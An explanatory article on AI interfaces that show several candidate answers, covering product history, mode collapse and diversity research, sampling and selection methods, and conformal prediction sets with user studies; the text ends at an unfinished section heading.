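# Showing several AI answers instead of one

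## What it means to show several answers, and the case for doing so

Generative AI systems write text, draw pictures or produce computer code on request, and most can produce many different outputs from the same request. A chatbot usually shows its user one. Other products show several and let the user choose. For example, an image generator may show four pictures, and an email program may offer three short replies. Designers and researchers give two main reasons for showing several. First, people who can choose may end up with a better result, and one that is more their own. Second, answers that visibly disagree may warn people that the AI is unreliable on that question. Each reason depends on several assumptions about how models behave and how people choose, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

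### Why one prompt can yield many answers

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, builds an answer by assigning a probability to every word that might come next, drawing one word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, which announced Google's chatbot Bard, Hsiao and Collins (2023) called the underlying model a "prediction engine" and explained that it draws words partly by chance because a model that always picked the most probable word would not write very creatively. Each word drawn changes the probabilities for later words, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge at the third word and reach opposite conclusions. A sample is the complete output of one run.

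Suppose someone describes a red kite and asks a model to name the bird. The model answers "buzzard" with a probability of 60%, "red kite" with 30% and "osprey" with 10%. A single run has a 30% chance of being right, while a system that always showed the most likely answer would be wrong every time. Three independent runs include at least one "red kite" with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But there is also a 22% chance (0.6³) that all three runs give "buzzard", which leaves the user with no alternative to consider.

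In *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) use the term "generative variability" to mean that outputs differ in character or quality even when the user's input stays the same. They say designers have to plan for this, since older design guidelines assumed that the same click does the same thing each time.

### Forms of candidate set

A candidate set is the group of answers, drafts, labels or plans that an interface shows for one request. A single-answer interface shows one output, which the user can accept, edit or reject.

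The simplest candidate set is several samples from one model, which can repeat an answer, as the three buzzards did. A top-k list avoids repeats by showing the k options that the model rates most likely, each once and usually in order, so a top-3 list for the bird reads buzzard, red kite, osprey. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) built an email editor that shows a top-k list of next phrases at the cursor. They contrast this kind of list with an optimised set, in which the designer also controls the mix, for instance by making sure that one suggested reply means yes and another means no.

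Answers can also come from different models. Dartmouth's *How can I compare the results of two different models?* explains to users of the college's chat service how to send one prompt to several models, or to several instances of the same one. Image grids are samples too, but four pictures are much easier to take in at a glance than four essays. Alternative plans are the hardest to compare, because two itineraries or treatment plans differ in whole sequences of steps, and their merits may become clear only later. A programmer who gives several coding agents the same task can at least run the results.

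Candidate sets differ from two similar designs. In the first, the interface attaches a confidence score to one answer ("buzzard, 60%"). The user then knows how far to trust that answer but has no other to pick. In the second, the model discusses alternatives within its one answer, such as "probably a buzzard, though a forked tail would suggest a red kite". This is often useful, but a single run produces both the preferred answer and the alternatives, and the user reads the alternatives after the preferred answer.

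### A short history of the idea in products

Phone keyboards were the first to show several answers. In the 1990s, T9, a text-entry system for number keys, used word frequencies to work out which word a series of key presses stood for. Smartphone keyboards later began to suggest completions and next words, typically three at a time, while watches had room for two. Buschek and colleagues remark that designers seem to have chosen the number to fit the screen, without studying how it affects the person typing.

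In November 2015 Google added Smart Reply to Inbox, its email app at the time, so that people could answer a message with a tap. Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) reports that when engineers first generated the model's three most likely replies, all three proposed meeting tomorrow, which was "not really much of a choice for users". The engineers then added a second system that measured how close two replies were in meaning, so the app could offer replies that differed in substance. *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) reported that the feature accounted for about 12% of replies in Inbox on mobile devices.

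Showing several candidates became the normal format for image generators. *Variation and Upscale Functions in Midjourney* (2024), a beginner's guide from the American Society of Landscape Architects, describes the layout of Midjourney, a popular generator, as a grid of four images with buttons to pick one, make variations on it, or discard all four and generate a new set.

Bard brought the idea to chat when it opened on 21 March 2023. It often gave users a few drafts of a response and let them pick one as a starting point. Smithsonian Magazine counted three drafts per prompt and called this a major difference from other chatbots, while MakeUseOf compared the drafts to the multiple images people already got from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. According to Google's *Release updates*, the company made the drafts more distinct from one another in April 2023 and renamed the product Gemini in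 February 2024. Gizmodo tried Gemini and found that it showed one draft, kept the others behind a button, and sometimes offered alternatives that were not very different from the original. Smart Reply's engineers had the same problem nine years earlier. It is now called mode collapse, a model's tendency to return nearly the same output each time even though other good ones exist.

Side-by-side responses in chat have a different purpose. The user chooses between them, but the choice is mainly data for the company that makes the model. In September 2023 Google began occasionally showing Bard users two drafts side by side and asking which they preferred, in order to improve the model. ChatGPT has done the same. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, quotes ChatGPT's prompt as "Which response do you prefer?" The user who posted it deleted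 the chat whenever the question appeared.

These features survived unevenly into 2026. In June, Midjourney's documentation still described its grid, with a numbered button for separating each image from the rest. Gmail still suggested replies, and 9to5Google reported that these now took the whole thread into account. In August, Google's help page *Use Gemini Apps* still explained how to open other drafts, for some prompts and only for the latest response. In April, another Google help page, *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, described a slower method, in which users ask for a new response and then use arrows to move between the versions. Help pages can lag behind the product, so neither page is firm proof of what a given user saw.

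OpenAI's newest features mostly do not show several answers. The *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 introduce three features, none of which is a candidate set: side-by-side comparisons of things within a single answer, a single predicted next message in the company's coding tool that the user may accept or ignore, and agents that divide a task between them. Google's *Release Notes* for August 2025 describe a mode named Deep Think, which generates parallel streams of thought but delivers one response, so the user does not see the variety.

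Showing several options has lasted best where a person can judge each one in a second or two. For longer text, a single answer is the norm. This may be partly because chat interfaces borrowed from messaging apps, where people usually answer a message with one reply. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces the look of chat interfaces, including the turn-taking and blinking dots, to those apps.

### The choice argument

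The case for letting people choose has five premises.

1. The set contains something better than the single answer would have been.
2. The options differ in ways that matter.
3. The user can tell which option is better.
4. Comparing the options costs less than it gains.
5. The presentation does not decide for the user.

If all five hold, the resulting choice is better than the single answer, and it is more the user's own.

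Premise 1 is the easiest to defend. Weisz and colleagues advise designers to generate multiple outputs because this raises the chance that one of them fits the user's need. Coverage is the share of cases in which the candidate set contains a correct answer. The bird example supports their advice, since coverage of the red kite rose from 30% with one sample to 66% with three.

Coverage alone doesn't help the user, though. Someone who picks blindly from three samples is right 30% of the time, the same as with one sample, because a random pick from random draws is another random draw. Any improvement has to come from premise 3. In this example, the user does better with three samples only if they pick the red kite more than 46% of the time when it is among them (0.30 divided by 0.66). If the bird had been a buzzard, an interface that showed only the model's likeliest answer would have been right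 every time, and extra options could only have led the user to a wrong answer.

A further difficulty is that a system can generate several answers without showing them all. Weisz and colleagues note in their advice that multiple outputs may be "hidden or visible". A system can draw many samples, select one by some automatic test and show only that one. Showing the whole set is better only if the user knows something the test misses. Users often do, for example because they saw the bird's tail or know how their manager takes a joke. If the test selects as well as the user would, premise 1 is a reason to generate several answers but not to show them.

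Premise 2 failed in the first version of Smart Reply. It offered three replies that all proposed meeting tomorrow and differed only in wording, when users needed to choose between yes and no. Which differences matter depends on the task. For someone polishing a condolence letter, the differences in wording matter most.

On premise 4, Buschek and colleagues describe a trade-off between efficiency and ideation, meaning help with what to write next and how to put it. More suggestions take longer to read but may contain more ideas. Reading three reply buttons takes a moment, but reading three long reports could take an afternoon, and a user who skims them to save time is no longer really comparing them.

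Premise 5 bears most directly on whether the choice is the user's own. An interface has to put some option first and may preselect one, and a person or program decides what to leave out. In the layout Gizmodo found, Gemini offered several drafts but showed only one to a user who did nothing, so in practice it was close to a single-answer interface.

Part of the worry about showing a single answer is anchoring, in which the first value or answer a person sees influences their later judgment. Someone who reads "£400" before estimating the price of a repair tends to guess closer to £400 than they otherwise would, even if they think that figure is wrong. The same can happen with a diagnosis or an opening sentence. A single-answer interface gives users one anchor before they have formed a view. Showing several answers gives them competing anchors, which may weaken the effect, or may just lead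 them to anchor on the top answer. The whole set can also act as an anchor, so someone who has read the names of three birds of prey may not think of a fourth.

### The warning argument

Showing several answers might also protect people from overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output when they could have done better. A user who accepts the wrong answer "buzzard" with a bird guide open on the table has overrelied, but someone with no guide and no knowledge of birds has not, because they had no better judgment to use. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) treats repeatedly copying and pasting a chatbot's responses into one's own document as a warning sign. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) identifies both the design of applications and the models themselves as sources of difficulty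 with trust, and describes how to support people's critical thinking about outputs as an open question.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, give the reasoning in its clearest form. A single, definitive-looking response hides the fact that the model drew it from a range of plausible ones. The user may conclude that the model is certain and that it has one answer to each question. Several responses side by side would show what the model asserts consistently and what it does not. As premises:

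1. A model's errors vary between samples.
2. Users see the variation.
3. Users respond to it by checking.

Therefore showing several answers reduces overreliance.

Premise 1 holds for only some errors. Swoopes and colleagues print ten answers from GPT-4, a model from 2023, to a small puzzle. Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister; Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother. The answer has to be Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers name Keira in their first sentence. A reader who saw three of the ten at random would have a 47% chance of seeing only answers that open with Keira. When a model makes a systematic error, meaning one it repeats in most of its samples, the candidate set is worse than uninformative because the agreement looks like confirmation.

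Premise 2 also depends on whether the set consists of samples or a top-3 list. If the model had given "buzzard" 98% and the other two birds 1% each, three samples would all have agreed 94% of the time, and the user could have taken the agreement as a sign of the model's confidence. A top-3 list would still have shown three different birds. Without probabilities, such a list looks the same whether the model is nearly sure or close to guessing.

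As for premise 3, checking means consulting something outside the set of answers, such as a reference book, a calculation or a colleague. People who notice a disagreement can more easily go with the majority or with the answer they like best. Comparing three wrong answers also takes effort, and someone who has done it may trust the one they pick more than they would have trusted a single answer.

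The warning argument applies to fewer cases than the choice argument, because answers can differ without any of them being wrong. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2023) observes that some or all of a model's differing outputs may satisfy the user. Three different birthday greetings can all be good, but if a model gives three different names for one bird, at least two are wrong. The two arguments can also favor opposite designs. Removing near-duplicates, as Smart Reply's engineers did, gives people a real choice, but it also removes the repetition from which they could have judged the model's confidence.

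## Getting genuinely different answers from one model

The choice argument holds only if the options differ in ways that matter to the person choosing. Language models are poor at producing such options on their own, and every known way of getting more variety has a drawback, usually lower quality or more computing time.

### Wording, content and approach

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My neighbor Tom's dog barks all night. What should I write to him?" Two answers can differ in their wording, in what they propose, or in how they approach the problem.

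| What differs | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Hi Tom, could you keep Rex indoors after ten?" | "Hello Tom, would you mind having Rex inside from ten o'clock?" |
| Content | "Hi Tom, could you keep Rex indoors after ten?" | "Hi Tom, could we split the cost of a dog trainer?" |
| Approach | A note to Tom | Advice to skip the note and knock on his door one quiet afternoon |

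If a user finds the first draft of a note to a neighbor too blunt, a second wording helps. But if the neighbor has already ignored two notes, ten more polite ones won't help, and the user needs a different approach.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, turned this idea into a test. They count two answers as different only if someone who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one. They labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to apply it. On the remaining 100 pairs, the model agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, so its counts are approximate.

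Models vary their wording much more readily than their content. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of openly published models, before and after its developers turned it from a raw text predictor into an assistant. In story writing, their index of variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their index of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model also preferred the assistant's stories to the raw model's more than 97% of the time. A reader would probably be happy with any one of the assistant's stories and would gain little from seeing three.

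### How much models repeat themselves

*NoveltyBench* collected ten answers to each prompt from 20 models, most released in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the best car to get in 2023, all five answers printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight of the researchers answered the same question, and each named a different car.

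Small models varied more. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, gave 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, but many of them were bad. On a second measure, which counts only new answers and weights them by quality, it scored 2.81 out of 10, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

Switching between models may not help much either. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compared the answers in pairs on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models answered that time is a river, and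 a smaller group of answers described it as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these similarity scores exaggerate the problem, because any two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers do repeat some ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest. There is also no good human comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of people given the same request might well repeat the metaphor too.

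Newer models still usually compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and the river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so answers to other requests should vary more. About a sixth of the answers, mostly from five of the models, offered several metaphors instead of one. Of the answers with a single metaphor, 85% used the river. Three of these single-metaphor answers, picked at random, would all use the river about 62% of the time.

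Current models can also get stuck on answers that aren't obvious. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city anywhere in the world. Showing a user that answer three times would be no more useful than showing it once.

Tests of originality can miss this kind of repetition. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) asked ten models to imagine a creature from another planet and counted how many of ten features, such as walking on legs, departed from those of animals on Earth. With a plain request, the models' creatures departed more often on average than those of 100 human volunteers. But the score compares each creature with Earth's animals, not with the model's other creatures, so a model that described the same floating crystal 30 times could score very well.

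### Why trained models favor a few answers

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a base model to predict text from a large collection of documents. Then they train it to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, people compare or rate answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers those people like.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the preferences of human raters. Psychologists have long known that people like text that is familiar and easy to take in. A rater who sees two equally good jokes may therefore give the more predictable one a higher mark. The researchers found that in 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, the answer a base model was more likely to produce still tended to get higher marks for helpfulness.

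A short derivation shows how a mild taste for the familiar can squeeze out other answers. Let π_ref be the probability that the reference model, usually the base model, gives to an answer. This serves as a measure of how familiar the answer is. The rater's reward is then

reward = true quality + α · log π_ref

where α is the strength of the taste for familiar text, and α = 0 means no such taste. Preference training looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A number β sets the size of that penalty. The solution to this problem is well known: multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Putting in the reward gives

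new probability ∝ π_ref · exp(true quality/β) · exp(α · log π_ref/β)

The last factor is just π_ref raised to the power α/β, so the two familiarity terms combine:

new probability ∝ π_ref^γ · exp(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for each and cancels out. This leaves only the power γ, which is greater than 1 whenever α is above zero.

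Suppose three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ = 3. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The chance that three samples are identical was 16% before training (0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³) and is 48% after it. The raters never said that the first answer was better, but training applied their taste as a tiebreaker every time. A weaker penalty β increases the effect, and as γ becomes very large the model gives only the first answer.

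The value γ = 3 is only an illustration. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model is used to measure familiarity. These estimates don't directly give γ for a real chatbot, because they are based on familiarity per word-piece, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

The bigger problem for this account is that the derivation covers preference training, and much of the variety has gone by then. The same researchers measured the variety of poems from one family of models at each stage. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the loss came before the preference stage. Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern in Olmo 3, across 15 tasks. The version that reasons before answering lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and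 only 4% more in preference training. A second version, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, lost 38% in fine-tuning and then 23% in preference training. The reasoning version learned from examples written by just two other models, and unsurprisingly came to sound like them. Raters' taste for the familiar is probably real, but it looks like one cause among several.

Some other causes are mundane. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the hidden markers separating the user's turn from the model's reduce variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern involving lighthouses and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data.

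### Raising the temperature

Temperature is a setting that flattens the probabilities a model draws from. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. In the example above, a temperature of 3 would exactly reverse the sharpening, restoring 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Real models apply temperature to each next word, though, not to whole answers. A higher temperature makes good but neglected words more likely, along with words that make no sense. Suppose it gives each word a 1% chance of being nonsense. A ten-word reply would contain no nonsense about 90% of the time, but a 200-word answer only about 13% of the time.

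Raising the temperature and cutting off the unlikely words works less well than one might expect, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues show why. They examined the ranked lists of next words in 14 models and found sensible and senseless words mixed together far down the list. A strict cutoff therefore removes good alternatives, while a loose one lets in senseless words. The losses multiply from word to word, so they hurt long answers most. Jiang and colleagues tried a cutoff rule called min-p at a temperature of 2, and 61.2% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that this result is strong evidence about other methods, since their own reanalysis found no sign that min-p increases variety.

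### Asking for several answers in one reply

A model that writes its second answer without seeing the first can't deliberately avoid repeating it. *NoveltyBench* compared several ways to get more varied answers from three leading models of the time. Rephrasing the request helped only a little, as did a general instruction to give each user a novel answer. Asking for a different answer while the earlier ones stayed in the conversation worked best. All three models then gave about as many distinct answers as eight human writers did.

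Schaeffer and colleagues tested rewording on newer models. Telling a model that it is a poet known for startling imagery spread the embeddings much farther apart. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The persona seems to have made the wording fresher more reliably than it added new ideas.

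A blunter instruction can have a large effect. In *AlienBench*, GPT-6 Astra's creatures differed from Earth's animals on 3.1 of the ten features with the plain request, and on 9.6 when the prompt asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth.

Verbalized sampling means prompting the model to write several responses at once, say five, with a probability next to each. The idea is that a model will give its most typical response to any request. If asked for a joke about coffee, it gives one stock joke, but if asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives a varied set that should be closer to what the base model learned. In one check, the researchers asked for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large training corpus, while simply asking for a state kept producing California and Texas.

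Human judges rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five. The probabilities added more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers, using simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 89.8% of the range and verbalized sampling covered 84.3%. With a small Llama model, the two were about equal. When building a candidate set, asking for several answers at once matters most, and the probabilities are optional.

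The probabilities that a model writes beside its answers are useful even if they are inaccurate, because asking for answers with a probability below 10% can push the model toward rarer ones. But these figures are generated text, and they can differ from the probabilities the model actually samples from. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines this gap. In one of its prompts, a model is told that it gave the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs and is asked to do better.

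In the creative writing tests, the plain list and the basic form of verbalized sampling both lowered quality somewhat, though less for larger models than for smaller ones. Quality also fell when the researchers asked for too many answers in one reply. On factual questions with many right answers, nearly all the listed answers were still correct.

### Picking a varied set from a larger pool

A system can also generate far more answers than it shows and then choose a few that differ. Google's Smart Reply did this to suggest three replies of only a few words each. In *Smart Reply* (2016), Kannan, Kurach and colleagues introduced a way to group replies by meaning using only a modest amount of labeled data. According to *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), the system scored a fixed collection of short replies against the incoming email and kept roughly the best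 100. It then sorted these into groups and dropped redundant replies. Finally, it used the replies' labels to ensure that if two of the three suggestions meant yes, the third meant no, and vice versa.

When someone obviously wants to accept, forcing in a refusal wastes a slot on a reply they will never tap. Google evidently thought the tradeoff worthwhile, which makes sense for a yes-or-no question.

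Maximal marginal relevance, a method from document search, does the same job without labels. It takes the best candidate first and then keeps adding the one with the highest value of

λ × quality − (1 − λ) × similarity to the nearest option already chosen

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much quality counts. Say the first pick is "Yes, Tuesday works". The next candidate, "Tuesday is fine", has a quality of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.95 to the first. "Sorry, I can't do Tuesday" has a quality of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.30. With λ = 0.5 the second yes scores −0.05 and the refusal scores 0.15, so the refusal gets the slot. The user pays for the variety with a drop in quality from 0.85 to 0.60.

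A determinantal point process scores whole sets of options. For two options with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the score is (q₁q₂)² × (1 − s²). For larger sets, the score is the determinant of a matrix that holds all the qualities and similarities. Two identical options have s = 1 and score zero however good they are. If "Yes, Tuesday works" has a quality of 0.90, pairing it with the second yes scores 0.06 and pairing it with the refusal scores 0.27. A system that draws sets in proportion to their scores would choose the pair with the refusal nearly five times as often.

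The weak point of both methods is the similarity measure. "I can do Tuesday" and "I can't do Tuesday" share almost every word, so an embedding may place them close together. Schaeffer and colleagues found that embedding similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers express the same idea. To avoid this problem, Smart Reply used its labels and *NoveltyBench* used a model trained on human judgments.

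The pool must also contain different answers to choose from. In the earlier example, training had reduced the third answer's probability to 5%. Ten samples would include that answer only 40% of the time, while fifty would include it 92% of the time but take five times as much computation.

### Training for variety

Only developers can change a model's training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several methods. DivPO filters the training answers to keep good but rare ones. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many different valid answers. CrPO gives extra reward for novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. More varied examples alone may not be enough. *PRISM* (2026) notes that, in reasoning and coding, training can still collapse many solution paths into a single dominant one.

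Results from Olmo 3 suggest that developers can't simply leave out the training steps that reduce variety. Some versions skipped both the example answers and the preference training, and learned only from automatic rewards, such as for solving math problems. On average, these versions kept 93% of the base model's variety, but they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% and 80% for the two fully trained versions. This recipe is extreme, so it gives little evidence about the drawbacks of the gentler methods above.

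Jiang and colleagues want training to be part of the solution because it would work without users having to choose settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the *Artificial Hivemind* paper tests no such training, and that companies can also rewrite prompts without involving users. For interface designers today, prompting and selection are the practical options.

### When only one answer is right

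Variety can be useful even when a question has one right answer, though *NoveltyBench* accepts that people need consistent answers in health care and legal work. A student who can't follow an algebraic solution may well follow a geometric one that ends in the same number. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all of a model's answers and then among the correct ones alone. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, less than 10% of the variety that Olmo 3 lost in training was among correct programs. The rest came from mistakes, so it isn't worth recovering. On math problems, however, 57% to 64% of the loss was among correct answers, and on a test of following precise instructions it was 83%, so in both cases training had removed good alternatives as well as bad ones.

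Variety also helps when nobody yet knows which answer is right. On the programming tasks, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 solved 87.7% at the first attempt and the other version 81.2%. With 16 attempts, however, the reasoning version produced at least one correct program for 95.7% of tasks, and the other version did so for 98.2%. A programmer who can run the candidates would therefore do better with the version that is worse at the first attempt. Variety didn't bring the same advantage on grade-school math. The base model was right 56% of the time per attempt and the reasoning version 93%, but with 16 attempts every version found a correct answer for 94% to 97% of the problems. The base model's extra variety only made up for its unreliability, so a user would be better off with one answer from the reasoning version.

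Newer models show similar differences on harder work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests models on planning and modifying laboratory procedures. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were level with one attempt each. When the best of ten attempts counted, Kimi K3 gained 31.5% of the marks it had missed, while the three GPT-5.6 models gained between 19.6% and 22.5% of theirs. These figures are upper limits because they assume a scientist would always recognize the best of the ten.

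## Sets of candidates built to contain the right answer

A varied set of answers can still leave out the right one, and users can't tell how often this happens by looking at a set. When a question has a fixed list of possible answers, such as which of 16 kinds of object a photograph shows, a designer can control how often the right answer is left out. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's probabilities to build a candidate set, called a prediction set, with a chosen coverage. A coverage of 90% means that about 90% of sets contain the right answer. Experiments with these sets can test separately whether the set contains the right answer and whether the user can pick it out, which are two premises of the choice argument.

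According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s, and interest in it has grown enormously over the past decade or so. The method works on top of an existing model and isn't meant to improve its predictions. It doesn't apply directly to a request like "write to my neighbor about his dog", because nobody can list all the possible notes or say which one is correct.

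### From probabilities to a set

The designer needs calibration cases, which are examples with known answers that the model didn't see in training. The simplest version of the method has four steps.

1. Choose an error rate α. With α = 0.2, the set should miss the right label in at most 20% of cases.
2. Score each calibration case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. If the bird was a red kite and the model gave "red kite" 0.95, the score is 0.05.
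3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new case, show every label whose own score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration photographs of birds have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.80. With α = 0.2, (9+1)(1−0.2) = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.55. The app therefore shows every species the model gives a probability of at least 0.45.

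| New photograph | Buzzard | Red kite | Osprey | Labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Buzzard |
| B | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | Buzzard, red kite |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | None |

The model is least sure about photograph C, yet the user gets no help with it because the simple score produces an empty set. When this happens, an app can let the user choose from all the species.

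Another common rule adds labels, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a threshold that is also set from calibration cases. If that threshold were 0.8, photographs A, B and C would get one, two and three labels respectively. A larger set tells the user that the model is less certain. A top-3 list can't show this because it always has three labels.

The coverage guarantee holds if the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine calibration photographs. The score of its true species is then equally likely to take any rank among the ten scores, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. When it is, it can't be higher than the threshold, so the set includes the true species. The guarantee doesn't require a good model. A bad model produces high calibration scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets longer.

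Higher coverage requires more calibration cases. With nine cases and α = 0.05, the formula's cutoff is the tenth smallest of nine scores. No such score exists, so the app has to show every species. Avoiding this at 95% coverage requires at least 19 cases.

### Coverage is an average

Coverage of 80% is an average over all the photographs, so the chance that a particular set contains the right label can be higher or lower. Suppose 80 of every 100 photographs show common birds, and the sets contain the right species for 95% of them. The other 20 show rare birds, and the sets contain the right species for only 20% of those. Overall coverage is 80% (76 plus 4 out of 100), but someone who photographs a rare bird will usually get a set without it. An app that showed the empty set for photograph C would have no chance of including the right answer.

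Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that some applied papers have wrongly described these sets as giving "personalized" measures of uncertainty. A useful guarantee for each case is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. Designers can aim for a given coverage within groups, such as each species, but this requires more data.

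The 80% coverage is also an average over the sets of calibration cases the designer might have collected. A threshold set from only nine cases would typically have long-run coverage about 12 percentage points above or below 80%. With 900 cases, the typical error would be about one point. The guarantee stops applying if new cases differ from the calibration cases, for instance if people start using the app in fog.

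### Short sets against top-3 lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues ran a randomized trial with three tasks. People named common objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. The object task had 20 possible labels, and the other two had ten each. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw a top-3 list and 50 saw a conformal set.

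To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the top-3 lists missed the right label and used that rate as α. They told participants the coverage but not the model's probabilities or its ranking of the labels. People were more accurate with conformal sets on all three tasks. The table gives the advantage as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals.

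| Task | Average size of conformal set | Conformal sets containing the right label | Advantage over top-3 list (d) | Accuracy of the model's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 94.1% | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 91.8% | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.2% | 0.7 | 91.1% |

These are medium-sized effects. On the emotion task, for example, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists. Conformal sets didn't consistently save time.

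The sets were shorter than the lists, and their length also indicated how sure the model was. Either difference could explain the sets' advantage, and the trial can't separate the two. The advantage was greatest when the conformal set had only one label. In a follow-up on the emotion task, the researchers made the sets slightly longer, at 2.77 labels on average, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. At each set size, people were about as accurate as before, but they saw fewer one-label sets.

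A set with one label is a single answer, so much of the benefit came from leaving out two wrong options when the model was fairly sure, rather than from giving people more to choose from. The trial had no group that always saw one answer, so it doesn't show that sets are better than a single-answer interface.

On the emotion task, the set contained the right label about 92% of the time, but people picked it only 59% of the time. Someone who always accepted the model's first choice would have been right 67% of the time. The model alone was also more accurate than the people it was helping on the name task, but not on the object task. The emotion comparison is a little unfair to people, because the model had trained on that dataset's labels, while the participants had only 20 practice examples.

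On the object task, the model was particularly bad at some objects, such as bandages and batteries. People who saw its sets tended to do worse on these objects than people who worked alone, even though the sets had good coverage on average.

### When the sets get long

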